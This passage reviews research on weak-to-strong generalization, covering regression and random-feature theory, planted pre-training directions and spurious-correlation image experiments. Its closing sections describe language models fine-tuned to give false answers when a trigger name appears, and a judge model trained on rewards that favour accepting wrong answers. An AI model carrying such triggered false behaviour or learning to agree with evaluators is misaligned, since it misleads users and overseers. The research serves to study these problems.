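Zeinalpour and Najafi also looked for a setting in which one winning range disappears and the other survives. They raised the number of coordinates in the concept to 80 and gave the supervisor 64 features and the student 320. The large-p theory then predicts no gain until there are about 686 pseudolabels. The formula for p = 400 gives 731, and the student started to win at about 761. When they fixed the number of pseudolabels at 900 and varied the student's features, the large-p theory put the boundary at 101 features and the p = 400 formula put it at 118, which matched the experiment. In both cases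 the theory correctly predicted which range survives, but the large-p version put the boundary too low.

The negative control again uses a concept with 20 coordinates but gives the student only 10 features or only 10 pseudolabels. The theory predicts a loss no matter how many of the other the student has, and the simulated gain was always negative. The control guards against using the formula's quadratic equation without checking the theorem's other conditions. With 10 features, the equation's solutions would suggest a gain when the student has between 8 and 25 pseudolabels, but these solutions violate those conditions.

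A student with 10 features is an easy control, because it has fewer features than its supervisor and can't represent a general concept with 20 coordinates. The range between 143 and 649 pseudolabels is a harder test of the theory, because the student there does worse than its supervisor despite having plenty of features and data.

### Early stopping and the quadratic limit

Medvedev and colleagues (2025) introduced the random-feature design, in which the student has far more features than the supervisor and stops training early. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies the same design with an infinitely wide student and unlimited pseudolabels. In this setting, only early stopping prevents the student from copying the supervisor. The student predicts zero at the start of training, and after unlimited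 training its error equals the supervisor's.

In between, the student can do better than the supervisor because it learns different parts of the concept at different speeds. Oliveira and Paquette split the concept into spherical harmonics, which are wave-like patterns on a sphere. Patterns of higher degree oscillate more and take longer to learn. The supervisor's errors lie mostly in patterns near the limit of its capacity. If the concept has a much lower degree, the student can learn the concept and stop training before it learns the errors.

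If the concept is scaled so that always predicting zero has an error of 1, the student's error can't be lower than the square of the supervisor's. A supervisor with an error of 0.1 can at best produce a student with an error of 0.01.

The supervisor's error has a systematic part and a random part. Suppose a supervisor captures, on average, 90 percent of a single pattern. Its error is 0.1, of which 0.01 is the square of the missing tenth. The other 0.09 depends on which random features the supervisor got. Early stopping can remove the random part, but the student cannot recover the missing tenth. When the concept contains several patterns that the supervisor captures to different degrees, the systematic part is an average of the squared missing fractions, which is at least the square of the average missing fraction.

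Medvedev and colleagues proved this limit for the networks themselves. Oliveira and Paquette show that a student can reach it, up to a constant factor, when the concept is a single pattern. In an example with input dimension d, a concept of degree 2 and a supervisor with d⁵ features, the supervisor's error shrinks as d⁻³. Their phase diagram gives the student's error for different stopping times:

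| When training stops | Student's error |
|---|---|
| After learning patterns up to degree 1 | no better than a constant |
| After degree 2 | d⁻⁶, the quadratic limit |
| After degree 4 | d⁻⁵ |
| After degree 6 | d⁻³, the same order as the supervisor's |

When concepts are mixed, a single stopping time may not suit all of them. Oliveira and Paquette add a faint degree-4 pattern to the same example, with energy proportional to d⁻⁵. By the time the student has learned this pattern, it has also copied some of the supervisor's errors on the main one. The student's best possible error is of order d⁻⁵. If the supervisor has only d³ features, it can't learn the degree-4 pattern at all. When that pattern has energy proportional to 1/d, both models' errors shrink as 1/d, and the best student improves on the supervisor by at most a constant factor.

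These results are theorems about an approximation to the networks' errors. Oliveira and Paquette assume that the approximation becomes exact as d grows, based on related theory and simulations. They simulated the degree-2 case with d³ supervisor features at d = 8, 16 and 28, and the errors followed the predicted curves closely. But they used only eight random draws at d = 28, and a 3.5-fold range of d is too small to establish a power law without the theory.

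### Explicit penalties

Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, plant a difference in regularization. Their inputs vary equally in every direction. Zeinalpour and Najafi find no gain in that case, but Moniri and Hassani use ridge regression for both models. The best penalty for the supervisor is the noise variance multiplied by the ratio of dimensions to labelled examples.

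If the supervisor's penalty is at or above this value, no student trained with an ordinary ridge penalty can beat the supervisor. If the supervisor's penalty is lower, a student with more pseudolabels than dimensions wins with any sufficiently small positive penalty of its own. A student with fewer pseudolabels may need a penalty within a certain range, and for some supervisors no student penalty works. Moniri and Hassani's simulated gains matched the predicted boundaries well.

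With unlimited pseudolabels, a ridge penalty of size λ gives the student the supervisor's weights divided by 1 + λ. Suppose the true weights have a squared length of 1, and the supervisor's weights are the true ones plus unrelated noise of the same length. The supervisor's error is then 1, while a student with λ = 1 halves every weight and has an error of 0.5. This gain depends on scoring the predicted values. The student would be no better at a classification task that depended only on their signs, because halving a prediction doesn't change its sign.

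Moniri and Hassani also let the student penalise some directions more than others. If those penalties suit the concept, the student can beat even a supervisor with the best uniform penalty. This advantage is more substantial because the student now has information about the task that the supervisor lacks.

They regard it as harmful when a student loses information because it has fewer pseudolabels than dimensions, whereas Zeinalpour and Najafi find that this loss can produce the gain. The difference comes from the planted variances. When all directions have equal variance, the student loses signal and noise in the same proportion, but when the variances follow a power law, it can lose proportionally more noise.

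A penalty can also change how adding data and features affects the student. In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine random features with a ridge penalty and find that the student's error can fall faster with scale than the supervisor's. According to Zeinalpour and Najafi, more data and more features generally help in that work once the penalty is tuned, whereas their own unpenalised students often get worse.

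### Better or different features

*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) studies classification. The true label is the sign of the input along one hidden direction, which has a higher variance than most others. This higher variance is more pronounced in the student's features than in the supervisor's. Apart from scale, the supervisor's features are a subset of the student's, so the student could copy the supervisor perfectly.

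The supervisor trains on n true labels, and its accuracy approaches 50 percent as n grows. The student fits every pseudolabel, without early stopping or a penalty. Wu and Sahai prove that the student also does no better than chance with too few pseudolabels, but that its accuracy approaches 100 percent with enough of them. The tiny correlation between pseudolabels and true labels adds up over many examples, while the errors spread over a huge number of other directions and do little harm. As in Zeinalpour and Najafi's linear testbed, the student has far fewer pseudolabels than dimensions.

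In some regimes, the student succeeds when it trains on many almost random labels but would fail if it trained on the original, smaller set of n true labels.

In Wu and Sahai's setting, a nearly useless supervisor can produce an excellent student. The quadratic limit rules this out only for squared error in random-feature networks, with a supervisor that has already learned everything its features allow. Wu and Sahai's supervisor is bad because it has too few labels and weaker features, and they score only the sign of the student's prediction. The quadratic limit therefore doesn't hold for weak supervision in general.

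Dong and colleagues plant a different advantage. Their student's features can have a lower intrinsic dimension, so it needs fewer directions to express the task. Outside the directions that the two models share, the supervisor's errors average out, and their effect on the student is proportional to the student's dimension divided by the number of pseudolabels. Ten times as many pseudolabels leave about a tenth of that error, and there is no point beyond which more pseudolabels do harm.

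Zeinalpour and Najafi show that a student in their random-feature model must have more features than its supervisor to win. They say that a capacity advantage is necessary once the two representations differ. This is true of their model, but if capacity means the number of available directions, it is not true of regression in general, because Dong and colleagues' student can win with a smaller feature space than its supervisor's.

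### What a counterexample proves

One counterexample is enough to refute a claim that some condition is always necessary, and the regression models provide several:

| Testbed | Student's planted advantage | Early stopping | Explicit penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeinalpour and Najafi, linear | none | no | no |
| Zeinalpour and Najafi, random features | more features | no | no |
| Wu and Sahai | features that emphasise the concept | no | no |
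| Oliveira and Paquette | unlimited width | yes | no |
| Moniri and Hassani | a better penalty | no | yes |
| Dong and colleagues | different, more compact features | no | no |

A larger student, early stopping and an explicit penalty are therefore each unnecessary in at least one setting. These are mathematical results, so they hold without evidence from language models, however artificial the examples are.

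Moniri and Hassani write at one point that earlier work showed student regularization to be necessary, and elsewhere that it is necessary in some settings. The linear testbed refutes only the first claim. With equal variances and more pseudolabels than dimensions, an unpenalised student is an exact copy of the teacher, so it needs a penalty to outperform it. Early stopping is likewise essential for Oliveira and Paquette's student, which has unlimited width and data. Zeinalpour and Najafi's random-feature student does not need early stopping because its features or its data are limited.

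Zeinalpour and Najafi study students with no explicit penalty term, but minimum-norm interpolation selects the smallest weights that fit the training data, and a shortage of data or features limits what the student can copy. They describe this as a form of regularization. Their result shows that a student can win without an added penalty, but something must still keep it from reproducing the supervisor exactly, since a perfect copy has a gain of zero.

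The linear testbed shows that weak-to-strong gains don't always require early stopping, but early stopping could still account for most of the gain in every language-model experiment so far. Its importance can vary even within one setup. Oh and colleagues' neural network, for example, didn't need early stopping with 2,000 examples but benefited from it with 20,000.

The phase diagrams can't establish how often a mechanism operates in practice, which is an empirical question. The linear testbed has a gain at every fixed ratio m/p below 1 when α is at most 2 and p is large enough. This covers a whole region of the diagram, but the region's size depends on which parameters the theorist chose and doesn't show how many real tasks fall inside it.

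An estimate for real tasks would require measuring each quantity that the regression model fixes. The spectrum is the easiest to measure, since this takes only unlabelled inputs and the model's features. The noise in the supervisor's training labels and the concept's spread over the directions are harder to measure. Zeinalpour and Najafi draw the concept's weights with the same average size in every direction, so high-variance directions carry most of the signal. If a real concept depended mainly on low-variance directions, the same filter would remove more of the concept than of the noise, and the student could lose even with a spectrum that is favourable under the theory.

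## Planting a stand-in for pre-training

In most of the regression models, a formula gives the student's final weights, so the starting point of training doesn't matter. But pre-training has already shaped a language model's weights before it trains on any pseudolabels, and training a nonlinear model from a bad starting point can get stuck. Yao and colleagues therefore planted the starting point in their 2026 paper on pre-training.

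### Starting the student at a planted direction

Each input is a list of d Gaussian numbers, with variance 1 in every direction except one, the strong direction, where the variance is 1 + λ. The signal strength λ controls how easily the strong direction can be found in unlabelled data. The true answer is f(z), where z is the input's position along a single hidden direction and f is a fixed curve. The alignment ρ is the cosine of the angle between the strong direction and the hidden one.

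The supervisor and the student use the same curve f, but each has its own direction. The supervisor's direction has a fixed correlation γ with the hidden direction. The student sees one fresh input at a time, adjusts its direction slightly to bring its answer closer to the pseudolabel, and rescales the direction to length 1.

Principal component analysis (PCA) stands in for pre-training. It finds the direction in which unlabelled inputs vary most, and the student starts from that direction. PCA can't distinguish a direction from its opposite, so Yao and colleagues use the pseudolabels to choose the sign. The idea comes from *Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Pre-training and Transfer Learning via Single-Index Models* (Jones-McCormick, Jagannath and Sen, 2025), which studied students trained on true labels. Both papers justify the choice by noting that some more advanced methods, such as autoencoders,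 also find principal components in certain regimes. Yao and colleagues concede that PCA may miss much of the nonlinear learning in very large models.

The main simulations use d = 200, λ = 15, γ = 0.5, 10,000 unlabelled inputs and the cubic f(z) = z³ − 3z. With so much data and such a strong signal, PCA finds the strong direction almost exactly, so the student's initial correlation with the hidden direction is almost equal to ρ.

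The student could copy its supervisor perfectly by adopting the same direction, so any gain depends on the path training takes and when it stops.

### What the theorem requires

The theorem concerns a region around the hidden direction, made up of all directions that have a correlation of at least τ with it. Inside this region the true loss is bowl-shaped, with a curvature of at least μ. The supervisor's bias φ is an upper limit on how much the pseudolabels change the average gradient. Write α for the number of samples per dimension. The theorem has four conditions:

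| Condition | Formula |
|---|---|
| PCA can detect the strong direction | λ > √((1 + τ²) / (α(1 − τ²))) |
| The strong direction is close enough to the hidden one | ρ ≥ (τ + a small margin) × √((αλ² + 1) / (αλ² − 1)) |
| The supervisor's bias is small | φ ≤ μ√((1 − τ)/2) |
| The training steps are small | δ ≤ (μ/7G)(1 − τ − a small margin), with steps of size δ/d |

Here G is an upper bound on the average squared gradient per dimension. Under these conditions, the student very probably stays inside the region. As training continues, the upper bound on its expected squared distance from the hidden direction falls from the region's squared radius towards 7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ².

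A student can stay in the region without beating its supervisor. The supervisor's direction fits the pseudolabels perfectly, so the training gradient there is zero. If the supervisor is inside the region, the inequality behind the theorem implies that its squared distance from the truth is at most φ²/μ². The student's floor is at least twice that. The theorem can therefore guarantee that the student ends up closer to the truth than its supervisor only if the supervisor is outside the region and still has a small enough bias. Yao and colleagues give no worked example of such a supervisor.

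### The simulations

Yao and colleagues report the straight-line distance between each model's direction and the hidden one. This distance is 0 for a perfect match, 1 for a supervisor with a correlation of 0.5, and about 1.41 for directions at right angles.

In the first experiment, students trained for 30 steps at 21 values of ρ between 0 and 1. The student beat its supervisor only when ρ was above a threshold. In a 2,000-step experiment, a student with an initial correlation of 0.1 never beat the supervisor. Students that started at 0.7 or above improved quickly, levelled off, and then slowly drifted back towards the supervisor's level with further training.

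The appendix has one sweep for each of the theorem's conditions:

| What varied | Result |
|---|---|
| Signal strength λ | Below a threshold, the distance stayed high. Above it, the distance dropped sharply, but a student with ρ = 0.1 failed even with a strong signal. |
| Alignment ρ | With λ of at least 1, the distance fell smoothly as ρ rose and eventually passed below the supervisor's. With λ = 0.05, it stayed near 1.41 for every ρ. |
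| Supervisor's correlation γ, from 0.05 to 0.95 | The distance fell as the supervisor improved. Well-aligned students beat the supervisor, but a poorly aligned one failed even with a very good supervisor. |
| Learning rate | At very low rates, students stayed where they started. Between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, all of them beat the supervisor. Above about 10⁻², all of them ended near 1.4. |

These results agree in direction with the conditions, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. Before any fine-tuning, a student with ρ above 0.5 is already closer to the hidden direction than its supervisor is. A threshold near 0.5 would therefore appear even if fine-tuning did nothing. In the longer experiment, the students with initial correlations of 0.7 and 0.9 started at distances of about 0.77 and 0.45, well below the supervisor's 1. Plotting each student's distance before and after fine-tuning would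 separate its initial advantage from the effect of fine-tuning.

Distance is also a poor substitute for error in this design. Yao and colleagues define success as a lower squared error, but inputs vary 16 times as much along the strong direction as along the others, and the cubic magnifies large values. Suppose ρ is 0.65 and the rest of the supervisor's direction is random. The student starts closer than its supervisor, but by direct calculation its squared error is almost eight times as large. For the student to start with the lower error, ρ would have to be about 0.81. Fine-tuning may change this, but the plots don't show by how much.

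### Where exact checking breaks down

Although everything in this testbed is known, the experimenters couldn't set the supervisor's bias φ directly, because it depends jointly on the curve, the inputs and the directions of the models. They varied γ instead, arguing that a supervisor with a higher correlation always has a smaller bias. But γ alone doesn't determine φ. In another experiment they kept γ at 0.65, and the bias fell from 0.492 to 0.288 and then 0.218 as λ rose from 5 to 15 and then 30. Since they could calculate φ in that experiment, they could also have plotted the results of the γ sweep against φ.

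The cubic breaks two of the theorem's assumptions. One is that the curve's derivatives are bounded, but the cubic's slope, 3z² − 3, grows without limit. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that z stays in a range where the derivatives are moderate, so the cubic behaves like a truncated version of itself. However, with λ = 15, the standard deviation of z can be as high as 4, in which case the slope is 45 at one standard deviation and 189 at two.

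The testbed also breaks the assumption that makes the concept hard to learn. The theorem requires the average slope and average curvature of f to be zero, so that a learner has no simple trend to detect. The cubic's average slope is zero if z has variance 1. Here the variance is 1 + λρ², so the average slope is 3λρ², which is 11.25 at ρ = 0.5 and zero only when ρ is zero. Raising ρ improves the student's starting point but also adds a trend that the theorem rules out, so the sweep over ρ changes two things. An experimenter could remove the trend by using z³ − 3(1 + λρ²)z.

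### The 50-degree region

Yao and colleagues calculate how far the region is guaranteed to extend from the hidden direction for three curves. The angle is 6.1 degrees for a smoothed ReLU (roughly zero for negative inputs and a straight line for positive ones), 2.7 degrees for a smoothed leaky ReLU, and 0.6 degrees for a curve based on tanh. Only the tanh curve has zero average slope and zero average curvature, so 0.6 degrees is the relevant figure for a hard concept.

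All three calculations use λ = 0.05, the signal strength at which students in the alignment sweep made no progress. A stronger signal shrinks the guaranteed region. At λ = 15, the same formula gives about 0.4 degrees for the smoothed ReLU instead of 6.1. The cubic has no guaranteed region because the formula requires bounded derivatives, which the cubic lacks.

Yao and colleagues stress that these are worst-case figures and report that the region is actually about 50 degrees wide. Their evidence is a simulation of pre-training with a planted alignment of 0.65, in which the model settled at an angle of 49.4 to 55.1 degrees from the hidden direction, depending on the signal strength.

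That angle mostly follows from the correlation the experimenters chose. Pre-training pulls the model towards the strong direction, which they had set at a correlation of 0.65 with the hidden direction, and arccos(0.65) is 49.5 degrees. If they had chosen a correlation of 0.3, the model would have settled at about 72.5 degrees. The wider angle of 55.1 degrees occurred with the weakest signal, where we would expect pre-training to recover the strong direction less accurately. The experiment included no fine-tuning, so it couldn't show where fine-tuning starts to fail.

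They also measured the loss around the point where the model settled. With the two stronger signals, the curvature μ was larger than the bias φ, which they take as a sign that the region is intact. The theorem asks for more than this. If the region extends to a correlation of 0.65, μ must be at least 2.4 times φ. They also measured the pull of the true gradient towards the hidden direction, and it was weaker than the bias in all three settings:

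| Signal strength λ | Pull towards the truth | Supervisor's bias φ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.398 | 0.492 |
| 15 | 0.245 | 0.288 |
| 30 | 0.185 | 0.218 |

These numbers don't establish a gain, but they don't rule one out, because the bias may point in a harmless direction. This experiment also used a different curve, 2tanh³(z). Its derivatives are bounded, but its average slope is above zero because its slope is never negative. Neither curve in the simulations meets all the theorem's conditions.

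To find the region's edge, an experimenter could start students at many angles, keep everything else the same, and record the angle at which fine-tuning stops helping. In the learning-rate sweep, a student with ρ = 0.4, about 66 degrees from the hidden direction, still beat its supervisor, so for the cubic, fine-tuning can evidently work from starting angles well beyond 50 degrees.

### Is pre-training necessary?

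Yao and colleagues claim that pre-training is essential. Their theoretical basis is a result by Jones-McCormick and colleagues about students that start in a random direction. If the curve has no average slope or curvature when z has variance 1, and the number of samples is far below d², ordinary step-by-step training leaves the student almost uncorrelated with the hidden direction, even if all the labels are true. From a good PCA start, slightly more than d samples can be enough. But a little pre-training may not help. Jones-McCormick and colleagues also prove that when the strong and hidden directions coincide, a student with a small initial correlation can lose it during training.

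Whether this makes pre-training necessary depends first on the concept. Yao and colleagues say they chose the condition on slope and curvature to represent tasks that can't be learned from scratch, so the need for pre-training is partly built into the model.

Failure from a random start evidently also depends on the training method, not just the data. In *Gradient-Based Feature Learning under Structured Data* (2023), which studies similar inputs with one strong direction, adjusting the gradient for the uneven variances cuts the number of samples needed from roughly d³ to roughly d. That result is for a two-layer network, so the numbers don't transfer directly.

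The comparison with the supervisor is also uneven, because the experimenter gives the supervisor a correlation of 0.5, while the randomly started student has to find the hidden direction by itself. A supervisor that had to learn the same concept from a random start, with the same method and amount of data, would also fail.

Oh and colleagues provide a counterexample to the general claim. Their student starts from small random weights and their supervisor from zero, so neither has any pre-training. They prove that the student can still outperform its supervisor, because both models can detect the easy signal from the start. The two papers disagree more about what a typical task looks like than about pre-training. Oh and colleagues plant a trend that an untrained model can follow, while Yao and colleagues assume there is none.

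Yao and colleagues limit their claim to large language models, where they expect random starts to get trapped often. In their appendix, they argue that many other theories implicitly rely on pre-training. For example, they say that realizability and the robustness that expansion theory requires are plausible for a language model only if pre-training has given it good features.

This argument shows that pre-training is one way to meet those assumptions, but not that it is the only way. Experimenters have met some of them simply by planting good features. For language models, the case that pre-training is necessary rests on the same paper's study of Pythia and OLMo checkpoints, not on the theorem.

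The student with ρ = 0.4 also complicates the claim. It started farther from the hidden direction than its supervisor, at 66 degrees against 60, but outperformed it when the learning rate was suitable. Yao and colleagues conclude that gains are not purely an artifact of good initialization. The run shows that the student needn't start ahead of its supervisor, but it doesn't show that pre-training is unnecessary, because a random direction in 200 dimensions typically has a correlation of only about 0.07 with the hidden direction. The run is also better evidence that fine-tuning helps than the runs in which the student started ahead.

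### Drawing out latent knowledge

Pre-training could also give a student less precise knowledge than a single approximate direction. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) models a reward, such as a score for a chatbot's answer, as the sum of several tasks, each of which depends on one hidden direction. The student is a two-layer network with a separate group of neurons for each task. For each task, its planted knowledge is a subspace, a smaller space of s dimensions within the full d, that contains the hidden direction but does not identify it.

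The supervisor is a small network that has learned only the target task. The student generates inputs for the supervisor to label, and nearly all of them lie in the target subspace because of the student's planted knowledge. Awano and Suzuki clip each of the supervisor's pseudolabels y to a narrow range and replace it with y × e^y. This can turn a complicated pattern with no simple trend into one with a quadratic trend, which is much easier to learn.

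They prove that a constant fraction of the target neurons then align with the hidden direction in about s^(3/2) steps, regardless of d. These neurons start with a typical correlation of about 1/√s, which shrinks as the subspace grows. Unlike in Yao and colleagues' theorem, the student therefore doesn't need to start within a region of fixed size. Having the right subspace can be enough if the inputs and labels are also suitable.

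In the simulation, d is 1,024, s is 128, and there are two tasks whose hidden directions have a correlation of 0.3. The target task has 64 neurons and the other task has 512. Awano and Suzuki compared training on weak labels with ordinary fine-tuning, which used noisy true labels for the target task and inputs spread over all 1,024 dimensions.

| | Weak labels | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
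| Training steps | 10,000 | 20 million |
| Target neurons | suitable ones reached a correlation of about 0.95 with the target direction | had not yet converged |
| Other task's neurons | kept a correlation of about 1.0 with their own direction | reached about 0.8 with the target direction, losing their own |

A neuron is "suitable" if it started with the right signs and a correlation of at least 0.09. Ordinary fine-tuning overwrote the other task's feature before the model finished learning the target.

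The two methods also differ in their inputs and in how they transform the labels, and either difference could account for much of the result, so it doesn't show that weak labels are better than true ones. A control would use true labels with the same concentrated inputs and transformation. In the theory, supervisor errors only weaken the student's guarantee, so we would expect this control to do at least as well as the weak labels.

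Awano and Suzuki argue that the difference in inputs is fair because ordinary fine-tuning uses a fixed dataset, whereas a supervisor can label whatever the student generates. They add that even with the transformation, fine-tuning on spread-out inputs would need at least about d samples. That exceeds s^(3/2) only if s is below d^(2/3). In their simulation, s is 128 and d^(2/3) is about 102, so this second argument doesn't apply there.

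The comparison also leaves out the samples needed to train the supervisor. According to their theory, a supervisor that knows the target subspace needs on the order of d²s samples to learn this task, or about 10⁸ here, and they give the same estimate for ordinary fine-tuning. In the simulation, they built the supervisor by adding noise to the correct solution, so the student benefited from a supervisor that had not been trained on any samples.

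It is also unclear whether the student outperformed its supervisor on the target task. The description suggests that the noise in the supervisor's directions had a total length of about 0.1. If so, those directions had a correlation of about 0.995 with the target direction, higher than the student's 0.95. Awano and Suzuki count the student as stronger because it learns the target feature while keeping its knowledge of the other tasks, which the supervisor never had.

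They measure that knowledge by the directions of the neurons rather than by errors in the predicted reward, which also depends on output weights that they don't train. They warn that training those weights on the supervisor's labels would push the other tasks' weights towards zero, because the labels contain no information about those tasks. The student could then keep every feature and still stop using most of them. They suggest a penalty for moving the output weights away from their starting values, but haven't yet tested it.

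## Planted concepts in real images, text and language models

Yao and colleagues' testbed uses a single planted direction to represent everything a model learns in pre-training. Semi-synthetic experiments instead use pre-trained models and plant something else, such as a misleading cue, a rule for making mistakes or a set of invented facts. The table lists semi-synthetic designs other than Lang and colleagues' film-review experiment, plus one design that trains small transformers from scratch.

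| Design | Planted | Natural | What the experimenter can check exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects on misleading backgrounds | how often background and label match | images and pretrained features | which pseudolabels are wrong, and in which group |
| Language model with a marked error rule | the wrong answers and the word that triggers them | most questions and the pretrained model | whether an answer follows the truth or the rule |
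| Flawed reward for judging sums | the true answers and the reward for wrong ones | the pretrained model | which answer each reward favours |
| Simulated experts | the facts, and what each expert gets wrong and writes about | the pretrained model | whether the experts' errors are independent |
| Small transformers trained from scratch | the problems and their right and wrong solutions | nothing in the main experiments | how often each solution appears in training |

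### A cue that misleads the supervisor

Waterbirds is a dataset of bird images with land or water backgrounds. In its original training set, 95 percent of the birds have the matching background, so a classifier can do well using only the background. The other 5 percent are the minority group. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) uses Waterbirds and three similar datasets to study what happens when the share of minority examples differs between the supervisor's labelled images and the student's pseudolabelled images.

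The analysis starts with a regression model in which the errors can be calculated. The true answer depends only on core features, such as the shape of the bird, while group features describe how typical the background is. Both the supervisor and the student can express the concept, so realizability holds by construction. With unlimited true labels, the supervisor would learn the concept exactly, whatever the share of minority examples. All of its error therefore comes from noise in a limited number of labels.

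Let ℓ, u and t be the minority shares in the labelled, pseudolabelled and test data, and let k be the number of group features the supervisor uses. M is the squared distance between the two groups in those features, divided by the variance within a group. If the models share no group features and pseudolabels are plentiful, the errors are proportional to

- 1 + k + (t − ℓ)² × M for the supervisor,
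- 1 + (u − ℓ)² × M for the student.

The student avoids the k because it can't represent errors that vary with the supervisor's group features. But it also can't represent how the supervisor's answers change with the background, so it learns the answers the supervisor gives at the average background in the pseudolabelled data. A fitted line is most accurate near the average of the data it was fitted to, so the student's error grows as u moves away from ℓ.

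Suppose k is 1, M is 20, the labelled data are 40 percent minority and the test data are balanced. The supervisor's error is then 2.2. The student's error is 1 if the pseudolabelled data are also 40 percent minority, but 2.8 if they are only 10 percent minority. According to these formulas, the student does worse than the supervisor only if the pseudolabelled data differ from the labelled data by more than the test data do.

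The formulas may also exaggerate the danger. Liu and colleagues define the data as two clusters, one for each group, but the matrices in their proof omit the variance between clusters. Data from both clusters give the supervisor more varied inputs, which makes its fit more stable. When the missing variance is included, direct calculation gives a gain in this example instead of a loss, however far apart the groups are, as long as the student's own features don't separate them.

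### Group proportions in real images

For the image experiments, Liu and colleagues tested all 10 possible pairs of five pretrained vision models. They froze each model's features and trained only the final classifier. Besides Waterbirds, they used BFFHQ (faces, where age is correlated with gender), BG-COCO (cats and dogs in indoor and outdoor scenes) and ImageNet-9 (nine kinds of object on matching or random backgrounds). The test sets were balanced.

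The supervisor learned from balanced images in one condition and from images with the original, skewed proportions in the other. The experimenters then raised the minority share in the student's images while keeping the total number fixed. The table gives the number of pairs whose gain in average accuracy moved in the predicted direction.

| Dataset | Original minority share | Balanced supervisor: gain rose | Skewed supervisor: gain fell |
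|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 5% | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| BFFHQ | 0.5% | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| BG-COCO | 5% | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| ImageNet-9 | 0% | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The second result is surprising because giving the student more balanced images usually made it less accurate when the supervisor was trained on skewed data. The supervisor and the test set didn't change, so a smaller gain means a less accurate student. The pattern was weaker for accuracy on the worst group, where the gain fell in 22 of 30 cases. The pairs also aren't independent, because each vision model appears in four of them.

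The gain may fall because the skewed supervisor makes more mistakes on minority images, so adding them lowers the quality of the pseudolabels. This explanation is simpler than the regression theory. If the supervisor were right on 95 percent of majority images and 60 percent of minority ones, pseudolabel accuracy would fall from 93 to 78 percent as the minority share rose from 5 to 50 percent. The experimenter knows every true label and could hold this accuracy constant, for example by correcting some of the supervisor's mistakes. If the gain still fell, the mismatch in proportions would matter apart from its effect on accuracy.

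The balanced supervisor's errors should be less concentrated in one group, so adding minority images probably has a different effect, which is mainly to break the link between background and pseudolabel that the student could otherwise learn.

### Retraining on confident predictions

Liu and colleagues propose a remedy for large mismatches. After ordinary training on pseudolabels, they retrain the student only on the images where it is most confident. They also replace cross-entropy with a loss that penalizes disagreement less. If the student gives a pseudolabel a probability of 1 percent, the cross-entropy loss is 4.6, while the replacement loss is about 1.4 at the strongest setting they tried. The replacement therefore pushes a confident student less strongly toward a wrong pseudolabel.

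Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 combinations of model pair, dataset and condition. The mean relative improvement ranged from 4.3 percent on BFFHQ to 11.7 percent on ImageNet-9. The largest effect on worst-group accuracy was 32 percent, on Waterbirds with a skewed supervisor and balanced pseudolabelled images.

In the same condition, using all the images instead of only the confident ones lowered average accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, while going back to cross-entropy lowered it by 1.0. The confident images came almost entirely from the majority group, which is the selection recommended under the regression theory. They also nearly always had correct pseudolabels, so this result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations either.

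The retraining step uses no group labels, but the experimenters needed other information that a user may lack. They tried several settings for the subset size and the shape of the loss, and took any validation images they needed from the balanced test set. They also ruled out large subsets when the supervisor was skewed and the student's images were balanced, which required knowing that both conditions held.

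### Language models that follow a planted error rule

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to plant errors in language models. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, they fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a false rule when it contained the name Bob. For addition, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the answer, so Bob accepts 25 + 31 = 66 and rejects 56. They wrote rules for 12 datasets and fine-tuned eight models of up to 12 billion parameters on each, producing 96 "quirky" models.

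They wanted to know whether a model that gives Bob's answers still represents the right ones internally, so they trained probes (simple linear classifiers that read a model's internal features) on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one.

In the middle layers, most probes tracked the truth rather than the answer the model was about to give. The best method recovered 89 percent of the gap between a probe that had learned Bob's answers and one that had learned the correct ones. In a harder test, the probes were trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones. The best method then scored 0.79, compared with 0.53 for Bob's answers and 0.87 for the ceiling, recovering about 75 percent of the gap.

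Methods that train probes without labels did worse, and worse still when they trained on all the data instead of only Alice's easy questions. With all the data, the share of the gap recovered fell from 54 to 15 percent for one such method and from 54 to 36 percent for another.

Planting a rule doesn't guarantee that the model learns it. On questions about authors, Bob's rule was to accept anyone with the right first name, and the scores for Bob's answers and for the ceiling were both 0.64. On questions about regional capitals, they were 0.89 and 0.93. With so little difference to recover, some methods got scores of minus several hundred percent, which are meaningless. Mallen and colleagues attribute this to rules that were hard for the models to learn. For the capitals, another possible reason is that Bob's rule of picking the region's largest city is often right.

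Researchers testing weak-to-strong theory could use this experiment to check whether a model's features contain both the concept and the supervisor's errors. Probes trained on true labels did almost as well in prompts with Bob as in prompts with Alice. But these models aren't weak-to-strong students, because fine-tuning gave them true labels in half of their contexts. Some of the knowledge the probes found may come from those labels rather than from pre-training. Training a model only on Bob's answers would show how much of that knowledge remains without true labels.

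Later researchers have used the quirky models mostly as a benchmark for new ways of extracting knowledge, as in *MechELK* (2026).

### Training on flawed rewards

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the weak-to-strong setting because it trains a model on feedback with planted flaws. A 7-billion-parameter language model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit sum was right. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, while accepting it earned a reward of s, which varied between 0.5 and 1.5 during training. A high s represents an evaluator who likes to be agreed with.

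One group of models received a label describing the evaluator's suggestibility, another received randomly shuffled labels and a third received none. At test time, the evaluator for all the models had an s of zero, which was outside the training range.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | False-positive rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6 | 47.4 |
| No label | 51.5 | 47.9 |
| Shuffled labels | 48.4 | 47.6 |
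| Correct labels | 73.8 | 21.6 |

Correct labels clearly helped on average, but the results varied widely between runs. The model learned to use the label in six of the nine runs.

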